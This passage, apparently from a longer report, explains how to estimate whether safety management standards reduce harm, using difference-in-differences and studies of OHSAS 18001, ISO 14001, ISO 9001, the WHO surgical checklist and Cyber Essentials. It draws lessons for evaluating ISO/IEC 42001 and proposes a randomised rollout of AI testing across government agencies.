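- **Construct validity.** The measure may not match the thing researchers care about. An error measure that works for farm machinery may miss the errors that matter in hiring.
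- **Self-selection.** Companies volunteer to adopt most standards, and the volunteers may differ from the rest.

Even if a study avoids all these problems, its result may not hold in other settings. Lane discusses this as a problem of external validity.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose companies that adopted a standard had 10 incidents per million uses in the year before and 6 in the year after. Over the same period, incidents at companies that did not adopt it fell from 10 to 7, perhaps because everyone's suppliers released better models. The standard may therefore not account for the whole fall of 4 among adopters.

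| Incidents per million uses | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Non-adopters | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Estimated effect of the standard | | | −1 |

The adopters would presumably have improved by 3 anyway, which leaves 1 for the standard. This method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's:

$$(6-10)-(7-10)=-1.$$

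The estimate depends on an assumption of parallel trends, meaning that without the standard, the adopters' rate would have changed by as much as the non-adopters' rate did. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two rates moved together in the years before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven.

Difference-in-differences can account for adopters having always been safer, but only if the gap would have stayed the same without the standard. It gives a misleading estimate if adopters were already improving faster. If they had just hired a good safety team that would have cut incidents by 4 with or without the standard, the standard's true effect would be zero, but the calculation would still give 1. A company may also adopt a standard after an unusually bad year, and its incident rate would then probably fall anyway.

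If adopters and non-adopters start with different numbers of incidents, the result can depend on whether researchers compare percentage or absolute changes. Suppose adopters went from 6 incidents to 4.2 while non-adopters went from 10 to 7. Both groups improved by 30%, which suggests that the standard made no difference. But adopters had only 1.8 fewer incidents while non-adopters had 3 fewer, which suggests that the standard added 1.2 incidents. Researchers therefore often match each adopter with non-adopters that looked similar beforehand.

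Following a standard can also make an organisation better at noticing its own failures. Suppose adopters' true rate falls from 20 incidents per million uses to 12, but the share they detect rises from 50% to 75%. Their reported rate would fall only from 10 to 9. If the non-adopters' true rate fell from 20 to 14 and they kept detecting half, their reported rate would fall from 10 to 7. The standard would have prevented 2 incidents per million uses but would appear to have caused 2. Researchers therefore need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the adopter's own monitoring.

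Detecting a small effect also takes a lot of data. If incidents occur independently, each group in the first example would need about 130 million uses a year to distinguish an effect of 1 per million from chance at the usual 95% level. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group would need about 260 million uses a year.

### Workplace injuries and OHSAS 18001

Lane notes that nobody has applied her whole approach to standards, but researchers have used difference-in-differences to study certification. The closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 is probably OHSAS 18001, a management system standard for workplace health and safety and the basis for today's ISO 45001. An employer earns the certificate by putting processes in place and does not have to reach any particular injury rate.

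Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, a certification body. They matched these with others that had seemed about as likely to seek certification, then compared how injuries and illnesses changed in the two groups (difference-in-differences). They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

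They also found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. A customer who chooses a certified supplier therefore gets a safer one on average, but only part of the difference comes from the standard. One observational study is not conclusive proof that such a standard benefits an organisation, although BSI, which has a commercial interest in certificates, describes the research that way.

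*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), a larger Danish study from the same year, reached a different result. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 that did not, from 2010 to 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The gap therefore grew by only about one percentage point, though a comparison made only after certification could have credited the standard with the whole 15%. The total number of reportable accidents did not fall either.

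| Severe accidents, adopters compared with non-adopters | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before certification | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| Three years after certification | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.97 |

Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may have chosen to adopt the standard, or adopters may have improved while preparing for certification. If preparation explains the gap, the standard did reduce accidents, but too early for the before-and-after comparison to detect. Accident records from five or ten years before certification could help separate the two explanations, because preparation is unlikely to take that long.

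Chance probably doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree, because a further 20% reduction would have brought the Danish ratio down to about 0.69, below the bottom of the interval. The Danish result covers severe accidents, while the American estimate covers all recorded cases, and a standard may do more to prevent minor injuries. Non-adopters in the two countries may also have had different safety practices.

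Adopters also vary widely around the average. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a study of certified workplaces, found that a small group of them put considerably less effort into safety than workplaces without a certificate. Another small group did a lot of process work but little prevention, which the study calls a possible sign of "window dressing". An AI company could similarly hold every meeting its management system requires without changing any of its models.

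*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating Ontario firms for 48 months and compared them with similar firms outside the programme. It found limited evidence of an overall reduction in injuries. With COVID-19 claims excluded, injuries that caused lost working time fell by 19% more at participating manufacturers than at similar firms, and by 8% more at larger participating firms. There was no apparent reduction at healthcare, construction or smaller firms.

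Some of these differences could be due to chance, given how many groups were compared. The programme also began shortly before the pandemic, which affected injury claims in some industries far more than in others. AI researchers could face a similar problem if a major new model came out halfway through a study and adopters switched to it sooner than non-adopters.

### Pollution and ISO 14001

ISO 14001 applies the same kind of management system to environmental performance. A certified company commits to obeying environmental law, but it can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

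Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certification by December 2001. They measured the share of time each facility was out of compliance with clean air rules in 2000 and 2001. Before statistical adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After adjustment, they estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

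Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the adjustment. Potoski and Prakash modelled which facilities would join and used the result to correct the comparison for unmeasured differences. The correction implies that the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without the certificate. This is possible because facilities with middling records were more likely to join than those with perfect or terrible ones. Correcting for selection can raise an estimate as well as lower it, since adopters are not always the safest organisations.

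But the correction requires strong assumptions, including that a facility's emissions affect its legal compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. Potoski and Prakash got similar results without this assumption, but the model then depends on how the unmeasured factors are assumed to be distributed. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 52 days a year. Because they counted any facility certified by the end of 2001, some may have spent part of the two years without a certificate.

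Recorded compliance may also be a biased measure, because government regulators decide which facilities are out of compliance. All nine regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw ISO 14001 as a sign of commitment. If regulators were a little more lenient with certified facilities, recorded compliance would improve without any change in pollution.

Studies disagree on whether ISO 14001 certification reduces pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied over 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment. They concluded that encouraging certification might reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but that small firms and off-site pollution might need other incentives or regulation.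 Another version of their paper lists four earlier studies that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance.

Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits deter deliberate violations, while the management system helps staff find problems they didn't know about. They have no direct evidence for either mechanism. If they are right about audits, ISO/IEC 42001 might have more effect than the AI RMF, since nobody certifies compliance with the AI RMF.

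### Company survival and ISO 9001

ISO 9001, the quality management standard, is less directly concerned with safety. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to study what happened to employees when their employers adopted it. They found that adopters were far less likely than similar non-adopters to go out of business afterwards.

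These findings are favourable for employees, but they don't show that the companies' products became better or safer. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to adopt a standard and to survive, and matching companies on recorded data can miss differences in how well they are run.

If adopters and non-adopters survive at different rates, later comparisons of their injuries are also harder to interpret. Suppose dangerous companies tend to fail, and a certificate helps some of them stay open by attracting customers. The surviving adopters would then include a larger share of dangerous companies than the surviving non-adopters, and the standard could appear to increase injuries when it had only kept companies open. Withdrawn AI products would cause the same problem, so researchers should keep them in the results up to the day of withdrawal.

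### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items for operating teams, so it is closer to practical guidance than to a management standard. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported on its introduction at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist.

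Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to use a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked each hospital when it had started using the checklist and compared patients' records from before and after. The comparison covered 101 hospitals, with three months and more than 100,000 procedures in each period, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Deaths did not fall significantly, and the complication rate fell only from 3.86% to 3.82%.

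The study was large enough to detect an effect the size of the one in 2009. At Ontario's earlier death rate of 0.71%, about 700 patients would die in three months. A fall of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals, would have meant more than 300 fewer deaths, far more than the number would vary by chance. A 5% fall would have meant only about 35 fewer, which the study could easily have missed.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without really using it. In an editorial published with the study, Lucian Leape of Harvard argued that the hospitals' self-reported compliance was implausibly high (*Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist). A nurse can tick every box without the surgeon taking part. The organisers of a later checklist initiative in South Carolina believed that surgical teams had to change their behaviour, so they developed a twelve-part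 programme to support them (*Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*). Three months may also be too short for such changes.

Another explanation is that the original study overstated the benefit. It compared hospitals with their own past, so any other improvement at the time would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The Ontario study had no comparison group either, but it covered so many hospitals that an unusual change at a few would have affected its result much less. The eight hospitals in the original study also had higher complication rates and so more room to improve, although the Ontario study used administrative records, which may miss some complications.

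Later research hasn't settled the question. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that results varied. In one American study it covers, infections fell from 24.1% to 11.5% after colorectal surgery but rose from 7.4% to 13.9% after heart surgery, though the increase could be due to chance.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The Ontario result is more relevant to a government deciding whether to make an AI test compulsory, because ordinary organisations responding to a policy may behave more like Ontario's hospitals than like those in a pilot. But it doesn't show that the checklist fails when teams use it properly. To separate the two explanations, AI researchers would need to observe how organisations carry out a test as well as whether they report doing it.

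### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate for basic protections against common cyberattacks, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. Insurers and supporters of the scheme point out that certified organisations make fewer insurance claims. Certification may plausibly reduce claims, because the scheme requires specific technical controls. But a comparison of claim rates is weaker evidence than the studies above, because it doesn't show whether the certified organisations already made fewer claims before they were certified.

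Suppose that careful companies have a 1% chance of making an insurance claim each year and careless ones a 5% chance, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 30% of the others are, the claim rates are 1.4% and 3.8%. The rate for certified companies is 63% lower, even though certification has no effect on claims.

Claims also depend on what a policy covers, how large the excess is and whether the company thinks claiming is worthwhile. Insurers could produce much better evidence from their own records, which show how many customers they have and often how much each one lost. They could follow companies for several years before and after certification and compare them with similar companies that never certified.

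### What carries over to AI

The older studies make it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 could reduce harm. It has the same basic structure as the older management standards, and careful managers can prevent some AI failures the way they prevent some injuries, by making someone responsible for finding hazards. But estimates of OHSAS 18001's effect range from almost nothing to 20%, and there is no good reason to expect the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 to fall at any particular point in that range.

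The managers of a factory with a safety certificate control most of the machines that could injure its workers, but a certified hospital may rent its AI model from a developer that has no certificate. Researchers would therefore have to record which organisation built each model, which one used it, and whether each was certified.

AI also changes faster than factory equipment. A factory may use the same press for 20 years, while a supplier can replace an AI model a few weeks after an audit. The Danish study's three years of follow-up would cover several generations of models. If adopters and non-adopters buy from different suppliers, one release could easily violate the parallel trends assumption. Comparing organisations that use the same model for the same task would help.

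The harms from AI are also less well defined. Viswanathan and colleagues could use injury records that a government agency collected from both certified and uncertified workplaces. There is no equivalent record of misleading answers from chatbots or of applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected.

A standard can also affect organisations that don't adopt it. If an adopter's tests reveal a fault in a shared model and the developer fixes it, every customer benefits. Difference-in-differences would then estimate an effect of zero even though the standard had worked, because adopters and non-adopters would have improved equally. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, certification seems to have had little effect on certified plants' own emissions but to have helped inspectors concentrate on other plants, and total emissions fell.

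### A study that governments could run

A government could avoid many of these problems by introducing required tests at different agencies in a random order. Suppose 40 agencies use AI to draft replies to questions about benefits. The government requires each agency to test its system on difficult and misleading questions, repeat the tests after every model change, and stop using the system if its error rate exceeds a set limit. There aren't enough trained testers to start everywhere at once, so the government randomly assigns the agencies to four groups of ten.

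| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 | Months 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No new tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Group B | No new tests | No new tests | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Group C | No new tests | No new tests | No new tests | Tests | Tests |
| Group D | No new tests | No new tests | No new tests | No new tests | Tests |

In months 13–18, for example, researchers could see whether errors had fallen more in groups A and B than in groups C and D. The random order would stop the best-run agencies from all going first, and a better model that reached every agency at once would not distort the comparison. Researchers should classify agencies by their assigned start date, even if some start late. Otherwise, well-organised agencies would again be overrepresented among those doing the tests.

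Lane recommends collecting data before an intervention begins and having independent outsiders do the evaluation. Here, outside reviewers could check 500 randomly chosen replies from each agency in every six-month period, without knowing whether the agency had started the tests. This would avoid relying on agencies to report their own mistakes. The sample should include replies that staff wrote without AI, since an agency might respond to the requirement by switching off its AI system, and staff make mistakes too.

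The study would review 100,000 replies over 30 months. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 8,300 hours, or a year of full-time work for five people. If about 4% of replies contained a serious error at the start, the estimated effect would have a margin of sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. If each agency's error rate also varied by about one percentage point between periods for reasons unrelated to the standard, the margin would be closer to 0.7 points. The study could probably detect a fall from 4% to 3%, but not one from 4% to 3.8%.

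Researchers should also record whether each agency ran the tests properly and what it changed as a result. If errors did not fall, the researchers could then tell whether agencies had skipped the tests, ignored the results or made changes that did not work. They could also follow up with some of the people who received wrong replies to find out whether anyone had lost money, since an error in a letter does not always lead to harm.

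The study would underestimate the benefit if group A's tests led a supplier to fix a model that all 40 agencies used. The researchers could ask suppliers to log such fixes. They could also put all the agencies that share a supplier in the same group, but they would then have fewer independent units to compare. The study also couldn't measure the effect on very rare disasters, because 100,000 replies might not contain any.
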